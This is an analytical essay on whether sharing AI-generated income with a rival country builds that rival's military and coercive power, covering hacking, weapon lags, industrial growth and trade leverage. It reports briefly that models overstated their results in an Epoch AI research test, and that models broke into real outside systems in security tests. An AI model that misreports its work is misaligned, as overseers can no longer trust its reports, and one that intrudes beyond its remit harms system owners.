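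Defenders also start with full access to their own systems. The AI Security Institute's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute's engineers used frontier AI models to look for mistakes in their own cloud computing setup. An outsider would have had to break in before seeing most of it.

Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless expects AI to help attackers more (Martin 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). He reasons that an attack either works or doesn't, which gives an automated system a clear signal to learn from and act on, whereas a defender often can't tell whether a change has prevented anything. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, while a bad repair can shut down the company it was meant to protect. Companies therefore want a person to approve each step, which slows them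 down.

The NCSC's own forecast, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), predicts that AI will make hostile groups faster and more efficient and let them attack on a larger scale, but will probably not change what they want. If Chismon is right, a country that gives its rival general AI labour makes its own networks less secure for as long as its companies patch flaws more slowly than the rival finds them. In the guns-versus-butter models, this would mean lower output security.

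### Having a model does not mean having a target

Even a very capable model has to reach something worth attacking. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if it can attack many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on them from a general instruction. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating, and the AI Security Institute said its own results supported the rating. But real software is harder to attack than a simulated company. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a test on real software and hardware, found that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category.

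The systems that matter most in a war, such as those that control nuclear weapons, are often separate from the internet. Reaching them may take a spy, a stolen device or years of preparation, which extra AI labour does little to provide. Ordinary systems are much easier to reach. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real outside systems during security tests, mostly by basic means. A rival might therefore be able to disrupt hospitals and companies long before it could disable an army.

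### Weapons that need very little AI

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind Claude and GPT, are the wrong kind for governments to worry about. The mirage is the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on how much computing power was used to train it, so governments can prevent misuse by restricting computing power. American export controls on advanced chips rest largely on this belief.

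The main example comes from Ukraine, whose forces run small models on modest hardware. These models have millions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and are about a thousandth the size of even the smallest language models. The computers they run on have roughly one-fourteenth the power of one of the advanced chips that the United States has restricted. Another example is an image collection from China, made to train a model to recognise the radars and missile launchers on American and allied destroyers. A few engineers with the right pictures can build a system like that, and limits on large data centres would not stop them.

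Gupta and Reddie propose that governments judge an AI system by what it can do and what its users intend. This approach suits drones and missile guidance well. For those weapons, $200 billion of the leader's best AI labour might add little to what a rival could already make with its own engineers, although a general model could help those engineers write and test the software faster.

Their argument is less convincing for hacking, which they also list as a threat that small systems can pose. They published it in January 2026, before the AI Security Institute's tests showed how sharply results can improve from one generation of large general models to the next. But they also point out that Chinese companies have trained leading models on chips that American rules allowed, and the short lag of open models supports this point. A leader that withheld its best model would do almost nothing to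 keep guided drones out of a rival's hands, but it might keep the rival out of well-protected networks for some months.

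## How long does it take to turn AI output into weapons and working forces?

A rival that uses AI labour for hacking or intelligence analysis can get results within days. A new weapon takes much longer, because it has to be prototyped, tested and produced, and forces have to be trained to use it. The defence minister needs to know how many years those stages take and how many AI could save.

### A detector for submarines

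Submarines that carry nuclear missiles are very hard to find, so a country that has them can retaliate even after a surprise attack destroys its bombers and land-based missiles. Pruet and colleagues imagine that from 2030 AI makes research on underwater sensing ten times faster. By 2040, scientists would then know what they would otherwise have learned by 2130. The US Navy plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines and keep the last of them in service into the 2080s. Before that submarine's first deployment, detection science would be about fifty years ahead of where the Navy expected it to be when the submarine retired.

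Such a detector could use superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance. They can detect the tiny magnetic disturbance from a metal hull, but the known ones need intense cooling. A superconductor that worked at higher temperatures would be much easier to use at sea. In February 2026, Pruet and colleagues wrote that AI had shown promise in the search for one but had produced no confirmed breakthrough.

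Suppose that without AI the rival would need 22 years to get the detector ready: 10 for research, 2 to build a prototype, 4 to test it, 3 to produce a network of sensors, and 3 to train crews and work out doctrine, the military's agreed way of using a weapon. If AI makes the research ten times faster but changes nothing else, the total falls only to 13 years.

AI could also shorten the later stages, though by less. It could design the prototype's electronics and write the software that picks out a submarine from background noise, but a workshop would still have to make the parts. Simulations could catch many faults before sea trials, where the sensor would have to work in storms and near wrecks and merchant ships.

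*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) gives two examples of how long testing can take. The US Navy awarded the contract for the Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, in 2012. The helicopter first flew a year later but was not cleared for operations until 2019. Tests of the THAAD missile-defence system began in 1995, and the first system entered service in 2008. Its manufacturer blamed years of failed tests on rushed development and poor quality control.

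Expanding production takes time because factories have to be built and equipped. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that a new factory takes 6 to 9 months at best in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Training also takes time, even when the weapon is decades old. The United States agreed in May 2023 to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine, and the first arrived in August 2024. Ukraine needed several more months before it could fly them consistently, and during that time it lost aircraft in crashes linked to pilot error.

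If AI made the research ten times faster, halved the time for the prototype, and took a year each off testing and production, the detector would be ready after 10 years, only about twice as fast as without AI. The rival could keep the research secret, but it would struggle to hide sensors it was laying across an ocean.

### How well does AI do research now?

The submarine example depends on AI that can speed up science tenfold. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether models can make discoveries in AI research. Human researchers had recently invented a way for an AI system to learn from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI asked models that had never seen this method to invent something equally good, and gave them thousands of dollars' worth of computing for experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%, and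 both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already seen the human method.

Other tests support the same conclusion. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* presents two case studies in which agents tried to answer the central question of an unpublished paper. The agents had six days and did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that in November five models fell short of the target on 25 research challenges that required them to design their own experiments.

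These tests covered only AI research over hours or days, so they are weak evidence about materials science. AI does much better where a computer can check the answer, and in 2026 it has solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. Some of the work on a submarine detector can be checked this way, such as whether a circuit meets its specification, but somebody also has to decide which of many odd laboratory results is worth another year of work.

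Pruet and colleagues quote opposite expectations about AI's effect on science as a whole. Microsoft's chief executive wants to compress the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists, warn that AI might slow science if it makes good predictions from a flawed theory, because researchers might then keep the theory longer.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, try to calculate how much research effort a tenfold acceleration would take. They use a standard model from growth economics, in which S is research effort and A is the level of technology:

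growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 ÷ A^2.4

The power of 0.75 accounts for duplicated work when many people do research at once, and dividing by A^2.4 accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If research effort grows by 4% a year, roughly its rate since 1930, technology growth settles at 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4 = 1.25% a year. For technology to grow ten times faster, research effort has to jump about 21.5-fold at once and then grow by 40% a year. After ten years, research effort would be 21.5 × 1.4^10, or about 620 times its original level.

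MacAskill and Moorhouse expect far more than that. They think that once AI matches human researchers, its research effort would grow at least fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. They still conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, even after raising the increase in effort it would require to 10,000-fold to allow for scarce laboratories and slow experiments.

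That allowance assumes that extra thinking can always make up for missing experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a scenario in which experiments have to happen one after another, so each additional researcher helps less than the last. Technology would then grow by 19.6% a year, compared with the 15% their argument needs in that scenario, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. They accept that their conclusion is then no longer clear. They also expect progress to be uneven, with mathematics and computer science moving fastest. Even if they are right about the average, a detector that needs years of sea trials could arrive much later than new software.

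### Eight obstacles in the American military

Armed forces must also be willing and able to use what laboratories and factories produce. In a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, the former US Army aviation officer Steckler examined why American forces adopt AI slowly, using autonomous drones as his example. He also asked which obstacles would disappear in a total war against an equally powerful enemy.

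| Obstacle | Example from Steckler | In a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Object-detection models small enough for a drone perform about 30% worse than laboratory versions | More money and talent would help, but perhaps not with the hardest problems |
| Culture | The Army kept pairing Apache helicopters with ageing Shadow drones until 2025, though units had begun leaving the drones behind | Resistance would fade after early setbacks |
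| Bureaucracy | Two separate offices managed the purchase of one flying munition | Decisions would speed up |
| Politics | Congressional committees have repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring its Global Hawk drones | Most opposition would end quickly |
| Industry | The United States relies on China for drone batteries and rare earth minerals | Output would rise, but missing components would stay scarce |
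| Testing | The Fire Scout needed six years between first flight and clearance | Tests would be shorter, with a minimum standard |
| Integration | During fighting with the Houthis in 2024, a warship's captain put off installing AI software because of doubts about using it in combat | Large-scale changes would remain complicated |
| Oversight | Pilots waited from five minutes to an hour for permission to strike, depending on the war | People would still approve most attacks |

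The evidence comes from Steckler's own service, published cases and interviews, including some with Ukrainian forces. It shows that the obstacles exist but doesn't measure how many years each one adds. Some of the obstacles reflect America's unusual position. Steckler argues that decades of military superiority entrenched American habits, so a rival with more to fear might adopt AI faster.

Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system, and it has since cut that to as little as two weeks. One Ukrainian company sells AI guidance modules for $300 per drone. Steckler cites a 2025 estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the proportion of drones reaching their targets from about 10–20% to 70–80%, although their strikes remain imprecise. At those rates, an army with a million drones could spend $300 million on modules and increase the number reaching their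 targets from roughly 150,000 to 750,000. The modules would cost 0.15% of the rival's annual $200 billion.

But Ukraine still needs people to fly its drones. Soldiers told Steckler that a new pilot takes about three months to become minimally effective, and the country trained more than 50,000 pilots in 2025. Two weeks of testing may be enough for a cheap drone, but not for a nuclear submarine.

### Why more money may not buy a new way of fighting

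In 2023 the Biden administration launched Replicator, a programme to give American forces several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By the August 2025 deadline it had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblades, flying munitions that cost about $100,000 each, over a hundred times the price of Ukraine's cheap drones.

Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was a major cause. The programme had no budget of its own, so it depended on existing Army, Navy and Air Force money and contracts. A committee of the services chose the aircraft, and units received them without new guidance on how to use them. A larger budget would not have fixed most of these problems.

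The same military moved much faster with a simple design that already worked. In summer 2025 SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract for LUCAS, an attack drone reverse-engineered from Iran's Shahed. American forces were using it in combat less than a year later.

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that a military innovation spreads slowly if it costs a lot of money or forces an organisation to change how it works, and slowest if it does both. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. Aircraft carriers do both, and few navies have mastered them. Suicide bombing costs little but requires an armed group to change how it fights. Newer groups adopted it more readily than established ones such as the Provisional IRA, which never did.

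On this theory, the ministers' deal would cover the rival's financial costs but would not make the organisational changes for it. A rival whose air force is run by fighter pilots might spend the money on more fighters. One with fewer traditions to protect could overtake a richer leader, at least in cheap weapons. In an opinion article, *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Ferguson (2026) credits Ukraine's success partly to drone makers who work directly with combat units and change their products within weeks. In December 2025 the Pentagon published a plan to make 300,000 drones by 2027, while Ukraine expected to make ten million in 2026.

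Gross, in *Comment on Scharre*, expects AI to change warfare slowly because sensors, computers, weapons and people all have to work together. The US Army's Future Combat Systems programme, an earlier attempt to connect them, failed because it was too complex. Gross thinks AI may be useful sooner in maintenance and supply. In the 1991 Gulf War, a program for routing supplies and people reportedly saved as much money as the Pentagon's research agency had spent on AI in 30 years.

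He also thinks a crisis could force faster change, as the Second World War did with radar and the atomic bomb, but only if a country already had the scientists and factories. A rival with a slow bureaucracy could therefore spend its AI income on latent power and reorganise its forces only when a war seemed close.

### Robots that build factories

Historical lags all come from economies in which people did the work. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an "industrial explosion" in which AI controls robots that mine materials and build factories, power plants and more robots. Today, a country that keeps adding machines eventually runs out of workers to operate them. If factories could build robots to operate the machines, that limit would disappear. Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and MacAskill earlier described a related loop in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), in which AI also improves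 and produces the chips it runs on.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think industrial output could double every few years or even every few months. In one example, automated factories can copy themselves in two years, and three-quarters of them are used for this. The number of factories then grows 1.75-fold every two years, and so doubles about every two and a half years. In another, a $100,000 robot works five times the hours of an employee who earns $50,000, so it earns its owner $250,000 a year. After $25,000 in annual running costs, it pays for itself in under six months. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that growth might eventually become faster still, since fruit flies can double their total mass in less than a week.

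*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. If the economy reinvested only half of its output, doubling would take 20 months. The estimate is based on American government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. It assumes the production methods of 2017, AI that can do all human work at a competitive cost, and robots that the AI can control.

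Those figures apply to an economy that is already automated. Binder expects total production to take several years to double if we start from today's economy, because there are few robots and too few machine tools to make more. Electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

Once such growth began, small differences in timing would greatly affect arms production. Binder calculates that if output doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start produces four times as much as its rival. By the same arithmetic, a transfer of AI labour or robots that cut the lead to one year would reduce the ratio to two to one, even if it included no weapons.

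### What could slow the robots down

Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The world makes enough precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb, for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. They think that if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, factories could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Binder expects robot production to reach tens of millions within a few years. His estimate is higher partly because he counts all kinds of robots, and because Denain and Rivière assume that people still run the factories and mostly leave out robots building robots.

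Drone production faces fewer limits. Denain and Rivière think it could rise from about 16 million drones in 2025 to between 100 and 200 million a year by the end of 2030 without hitting especially hard constraints. A rival could therefore have a huge number of drones well before robots had transformed the rest of its economy.

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI may become but little about how difficult particular technologies are to build. Fruit fly populations show that physical things can double quickly, but they are weak evidence about how fast factories could. Epoch AI wants researchers to define a technology precisely, state what they assume about AI, and estimate the time and resources needed. It knew of only one public example, Binder's analysis of a basic solar power system that robots could build.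 He found that the system could double in weeks, so studying physical limits more closely will not always support people who doubt that growth could be fast.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani put more weight on institutions. They accept that AI will be transformative and that its abilities will keep improving quickly. But they argue that its effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change the way they work, which they must do before they can use those abilities. Steckler's evidence supports this argument for today's military.

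Binder replies that slow adoption would only delay an industrial explosion. He argues that if one country refused to automate, others that did would gain a much larger industrial base, and somebody would eventually accept the robots. He calls a few years of delay "a rounding error" compared with the uncertainty about when such AI will arrive. But a few years matter a lot to a leader that decides each year whether to keep paying its rival.

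### Estimated lags

The lags below run from when a government decides to use its AI labour to when it can use the result against others. The slow estimates assume peacetime institutions, AI that speeds up research only a little, and suppliers that need new factories. The fast estimates assume wartime urgency, research that is ten times faster, and factories that already make similar goods. Only the last row's fast estimate also assumes full automation. All the estimates are rough judgements based on the cases described so far, and could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

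| Kind of power | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking with an existing model | Months | Days | Reaching protected targets |
| Intelligence analysis and war planning | 2–5 years | Weeks | Connecting data and training staff |
| Surveillance at home | 1–3 years | Weeks | Cameras, databases and police |
| Economic leverage through AI services | 5–10 years | 1–2 years | Waiting for customers to become dependent |
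| AI guidance for existing drones | 1–2 years | 1–3 months | Testing and retraining |
| Cheap drones in large numbers | 2–4 years | 6–12 months | Components and pilots |
| A new missile or aircraft | 10–20 years | 4–6 years | Testing and production |
| Submarine detection across an ocean | 20 years or more | About 10 years | Sea trials and installation |
| Twice the industrial base for making arms | Decades | 3–5 years, then 1–2 years for each further doubling | Robots, machine tools and electricity |

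The leader's threat to stop paying would work best against the rival's slowest projects. Four years into building its submarine detector, the rival would still need six more years of funding. But it would keep any drones it had already fitted with AI guidance, even if the leader stopped paying.

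## Can money buy power if one country controls the best AI?

The leader's defence minister fears that the rival will turn $200 billion a year into weapons. The rival's defence minister may instead fear that the money will arrive on time every year but the leader will refuse to sell the AI systems, chips and robots that the rival needs to defend itself.

Countries have paid for weapons and been refused them before. Turkey had paid about $1.4 billion towards American F-35 fighters when the United States removed it from the programme in 2019 for buying a Russian air-defence system. The aircraft built for Turkey never left the United States. Turkey could still look for fighters elsewhere, but if one country controlled the best AI and everything that AI had invented, no other seller might have comparable weapons.

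In the extreme case, the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate all others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed such leads in *Superintelligence* (2014). Military dominance is the obvious way to get one, but in 2025 Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, asked whether a country could get one just by outgrowing everybody else economically.

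### Outgrowing the world

When two economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative size stays the same. Davidson expects relative size to change in an industrial explosion, when AI and robots build more AI and robots. The growth rate would keep rising, so growth would be faster than exponential.

Suppose the leader's economy is 50% larger than the rival's. At 3% growth a year, the rival needs about 14 years to reach the leader's present size. If both economies follow the same accelerating path, the leader stays 14 years ahead. But once both economies double every two years, a 14-year lead is seven doublings, so the leader's economy is 2⁷ = 128 times as large as the rival's.

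The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it refused to trade, the other three-quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. He thinks a lead in AI could get the United States past half, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would go from a quarter to about 73%. The comparison is weak, since Britain took four centuries and ended up with only 8%. But the United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

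Stopping trade would also hurt the leader, because no country makes everything it needs. Davidson thinks the leader might accept this harm if its economy was doubling every year or faster and would soon recover.

Davidson takes copying more seriously. A copier doesn't have to start from nothing as an inventor does, because it can take a product apart or train its own AI on answers from the leader's AI. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States. American AI companies competing for customers would teach German workers to build robots in German factories, which would leave the robots in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid sales that make its own country richer. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology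 from spreading. He thinks the most likely way to do this is for the United States and its allies to extend their export controls on AI chips.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment objected that a larger economy doesn't let a country dominate one with nuclear weapons. The American economy is about 15 times Russia's and 1,000 times North Korea's, but the United States can't impose its will on either. Davidson replied that a country so far ahead would probably find a way to disable those weapons eventually. A detector that found every missile submarine would help, though even with much faster research it might take ten years to build and install. Until then, a nuclear-armed rival has some protection regardless of its income.

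### What a tenth of the leader's income would change

A sharing deal changes Davidson's arithmetic. Suppose AI produces almost all of the leader's income, and the leader pays the rival a tenth of it. If the leader earns 128 and the rival earns 1, the leader keeps 115.2 and the rival ends up with 13.8. The ratio was 128 to 1 and is now about 8 to 1. It can't exceed 9 to 1 as long as the leader keeps paying, however fast the leader grows.

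But about 93% of the rival's income would then come from the leader, and the money would protect the rival only if someone were willing to sell it something useful.

### Would cash keep its value?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, thought Davidson had overestimated how much copying would help rivals, because people spy, leak and take machines apart at human speed. If AI makes the leader's research 100 times faster, then in the year a rival's engineers need to copy a machine, the leader will make as much progress as once took a century. Kokotajlo also expected fewer leaks, since AI systems would do the secret work and few people would know the details.

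Davidson answered that the copiers would have AI too, which should speed up copying at least as much as inventing. The two then realised they had been imagining different situations. Davidson had assumed that Europe could use American and Chinese systems not far behind the best. Kokotajlo had assumed that one country had superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, while everyone else had to wait months for it.

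Davidson suggested that rich countries could keep up by buying AI and new machines. Kokotajlo replied that the leading company would keep its best technology, sell only the second-best, and refuse to sell a machine to any buyer that might use it to compete. It would sell medicines, films and software, then spend the proceeds on minerals and labour to build robots. Once its robots produced more than the rest of the world, it would hardly need anyone else's money.

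Davidson's best counterexample was ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. ASML could wait six months and work with the runner-up if the leader offered it poor terms. Kokotajlo thought the leader could hack ASML, buy it, or pay its staff and suppliers to defect. Davidson doubted that hacking would work, because much of ASML's knowledge is in people's heads or on computers with no internet connection. He expected going around the company to delay the leader by many months.

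| Assumption | Davidson | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the lead | Others get similar AI while the leader is still building up its industry | A few months alone are enough, and the leader may use them to sabotage rivals |
| Speed of copying | AI speeds up copying as much as inventing | Copiers with weaker AI are too slow to matter |
| Competition among sellers | Several AI companies compete, so buyers get good terms | One company or government decides what to sell |

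Today's market looks more like Davidson's picture. Several companies sell leading models, and at hacking, open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones. But if research became 100 times faster, a four-month lag would equal about 33 years of progress at today's pace. Nobody has shown AI speeding up research that much. The rival's $200 billion may therefore buy a lot of security in the next few years, but much less if AI starts to improve itself quickly.

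### A model of the gap

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, put this disagreement into equations. The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them. Here x is the gap in the quality of their AI and z is the gap in how widely they use it. If neither bloc is short of hardware, the gaps change like this:

change in x = λₓx + βz

change in z = ρx + λ_z z

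Negative values of λₓ and λ_z mean that the gaps tend to close by themselves as the follower copies and catches up. β is how much a bloc improves its AI by using it, and ρ is how much better AI leads to wider use. Even if both λs are negative, the gaps widen when:

βρ > λₓ × λ_z

In one of Sytsma's examples, both λs are −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The follower catches up because βρ (0.005) is less than the product of the λs (0.0625). In another, both λs are −0.2, while β and ρ are 0.9. The leader pulls away even though the follower copies quickly, because βρ (0.81) is greater than the product of the λs (0.04). A lead can therefore grow even if AI doesn't improve itself. If it does, λₓ is positive and the leader's advantage feeds its own growth, as Kokotajlo expects.

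Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The gap closed in 20% to 24% of them, depending on the length of the leader's head start and how quickly investment responded. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39% to 62% of them. Lengthening the head start from 3 to 24 months hardly changed how often the gap closed, but it made 100-fold gaps more common.

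These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not forecasts. Sytsma drew λₓ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62% of the simulations had self-improving AI from the start. Roughly 78% of those reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of the rest. Extreme gaps would therefore be rare if self-improving AI is unlikely.

Sytsma also tested cases in which the follower waits until the leader is five times as rich, then tries to limit the leader's computing power and disrupt the supply chains behind its data centres. Medium-strength measures prevented a 100-fold gap in 68% of the cases without self-improving AI, but in only 6% of the cases with it. Strong measures taken earlier worked in about a quarter of the cases with self-improving AI. A rival that controls something the leader needs would therefore do better to use that leverage before the gap is wide, but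 the ministers' deal might persuade it to wait.

### Power from being able to stop trading

Sytsma stresses that economic dominance alone does not let a leading country force others to obey. But a leading country can pressure rivals without weapons if they depend on what it supplies.

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways in which trade creates power. Through the "supply effect", a country becomes stronger by importing things it needs, such as oil for its army. Through the "influence effect", a country gains power over a partner by being able to stop the trade. Shared AI wealth could make the recipient stronger while also giving the leading AI country something to withhold.

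When two countries trade, the one that would suffer less if the trade stopped gains influence over the other. Hirschman's main example was Nazi Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe. In 1938 more than half of Bulgaria's trade was with Germany, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's. Germany often paid its neighbours more than the world price for their crops, but in credits they could spend only on German goods. The high prices made it costly for them to sell to anyone else.

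Suppose the rival produces an extra $300 billion a year by using the leader's AI, and the leader makes a profit of $30 billion from supplying it. If the leader cut off access, the rival would lose ten times as much as the leader. But if a free open-weight model could do four-fifths of the same work, the rival would lose only $60 billion, and the threat of a cutoff would be much weaker.

Even very dependent countries don't always give in. Yugoslavia also relied heavily on German trade, but in March 1941 officers overthrew its government two days after it joined Germany's alliance, and Germany had to invade. Hirschman criticised his own theory in a 1978 essay for overlooking how dependent countries respond. A small country thinks about its dependence constantly and works to escape it, while the larger one has many other concerns.

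### Controlling the hub

A country can also gain leverage without being anyone's largest trading partner. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman pointed out that many global networks run through a few hubs. A government with legal authority over a hub can cut others off (the "chokepoint effect") and watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect").

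Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgium-based service banks use to send each other payment instructions. After the September 2001 attacks, the United States used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist funding. In 2012, under American pressure, the European Union made SWIFT disconnect many Iranian banks, which made it much harder for Iran to get paid for its oil.

Farrell and Newman add that a government needs suitable laws and institutions before it can use a hub this way. A government gains little from having a company based in its country if it has no power to give that company orders.

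### How quickly a government can switch off AI

On 12 June 2026, the American government showed that it had such power over AI. It ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

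The government later let some "trusted" American firms regain access, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). It lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Foreign users had been without the models for more than two weeks and had no say in when access would return.

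The government doesn't seem to have been trying to coerce another country. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way around the model's safeguards, and it argued that other public models could find the same minor software flaws. The order also hurt American customers, which would give the government a reason not to make a similar threat. Even so, a ministry abroad that used Fable 5 to run its tax system would have learned how suddenly it could lose access to the model.

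The episode also weakens the idea that competition among sellers protects buyers. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A buyer can switch from one American company to another, but both have to obey the same government. The buyer would be safer with a second supplier in another country, even if that supplier's model was somewhat worse.

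A supplier can also learn a lot from its customers. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to catch people getting around the safeguards. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that Anthropic agreed to tell the government about malicious activity as part of the deal to lift the order. This is a reasonable security measure, but it resembles what Farrell and Newman describe. A rival that did its military planning on the leader's machines would have to trust the leader not to look at those plans.

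### Chips

Leverage over chips works more slowly than leverage over AI access. Chips the rival already owns keep working after an export ban, so the ban mainly affects future purchases. The ban can matter more over several years, because the rival needs new chips to train better models.

In April 2025 the United States told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. The government relented in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology.

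Chinese officials then urged companies to avoid the H20 and buy Chinese chips. They were willing to give up some computing power in the short run to become less dependent, much as Hirschman's 1978 essay would predict. If the leader in our example offered chips as part of the rival's share, the rival might refuse some for the same reason.

### Rare earths

China also has leverage. It mines most of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals, and refines more than 90% of them, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Some go into the powerful magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. In April 2025 China began requiring exporters to get a licence for each sale of seven of these metals. The next month Ford closed a car factory in Chicago for a week because it had run out of magnets.

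In October 2025 China announced much wider export controls, covering more metals and also goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. American rules had long done the same for products made with American chip technology. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met later that month, China suspended the new controls for a year. Its threat to withhold metals had won a concession on technology, because the United States in return suspended a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to thousands of subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

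On 9 November 2026, the day before its suspension of new rare earth controls was due to end, China extended it to 10 January 2027. Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) reports that the two countries were negotiating a broader trade deal. By extending the suspension for only two months, China kept the threat of new controls in place during the talks. The licences from April 2025 also remain in force.

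China has tried to aim some of its export controls at the American military. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that China has suspended its general ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January 2027. China still bans sales of dual-use goods to American military users. The military ban could slow American weapons production while civilian trade continues, but only if China can find out who ends up with the metal.

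The leverage a product gives its seller depends much less on how much buyers spend on it than on how quickly they can replace it. The US Geological Survey estimated that the United States imported about $170 million of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2024, less than a thousandth of the rival's $200 billion. After China restricted rare-earth shipments in 2010, Japan took about a decade to reduce China's share of its supply from roughly 90% to 60%.

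### When a share strengthens the recipient

A recipient can judge how vulnerable it is by comparing how long it could manage without the leader's supplies with how long it would need to replace them. If its chips would last five years and a new supply would take eight, a cutoff would leave it short for three years, and the leader can threaten it with that. If it could build a new supply in four years, the threat would be fairly weak. The estimates below are rough judgements for a large country with some industry of its own.

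| What the rival receives | After the leader stops | Time to replace it | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash for salaries and pensions | Trouble once savings run out | Years of tax rises or spending cuts | Dependence |
| AI through an online interface | Stops at once | Months with a good open-weight model, otherwise years | Dependence |
| Advanced chips | Work for about five years | 5–15 years | Strength at first, dependence later |
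| A copy of the leading model | Keeps working but falls behind | Months to years for a newer one | Strength, while the model is still competitive |
| Power stations and factories | Work for decades if the rival can make spare parts | Years | Lasting strength |

Cash can belong to either group, depending on how the rival uses it. If the rival spends all $200 billion a year on public salaries, it will have to cut them soon after the payments stop. If it saves half, after ten years it will have $1 trillion, enough to replace the payments for five years. It would have to keep those savings where the leader couldn't seize or freeze them. Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves within days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

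A recipient is also safer if the leader depends on it for something. China could respond to a loss of American AI or chips by withholding rare earths, so each side has a reason to keep supplying the other. A poor country without such leverage could receive the same services on the same terms and still have no good way to respond to a threat to cut them off.

The two defence ministers therefore want the rival to spend the money in opposite ways. The rival's minister would build power stations, chip factories and a second source of AI, so that the leader could not use the payments to threaten the rival. Those purchases are also the most likely to help the rival build weapons later. If the leader insists that the rival buy services the leader can switch off, it reduces that danger but gives the rival a strong reason to keep the AI programme that the deal was supposed to end.

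## Does sharing income within a country also share coercive power?

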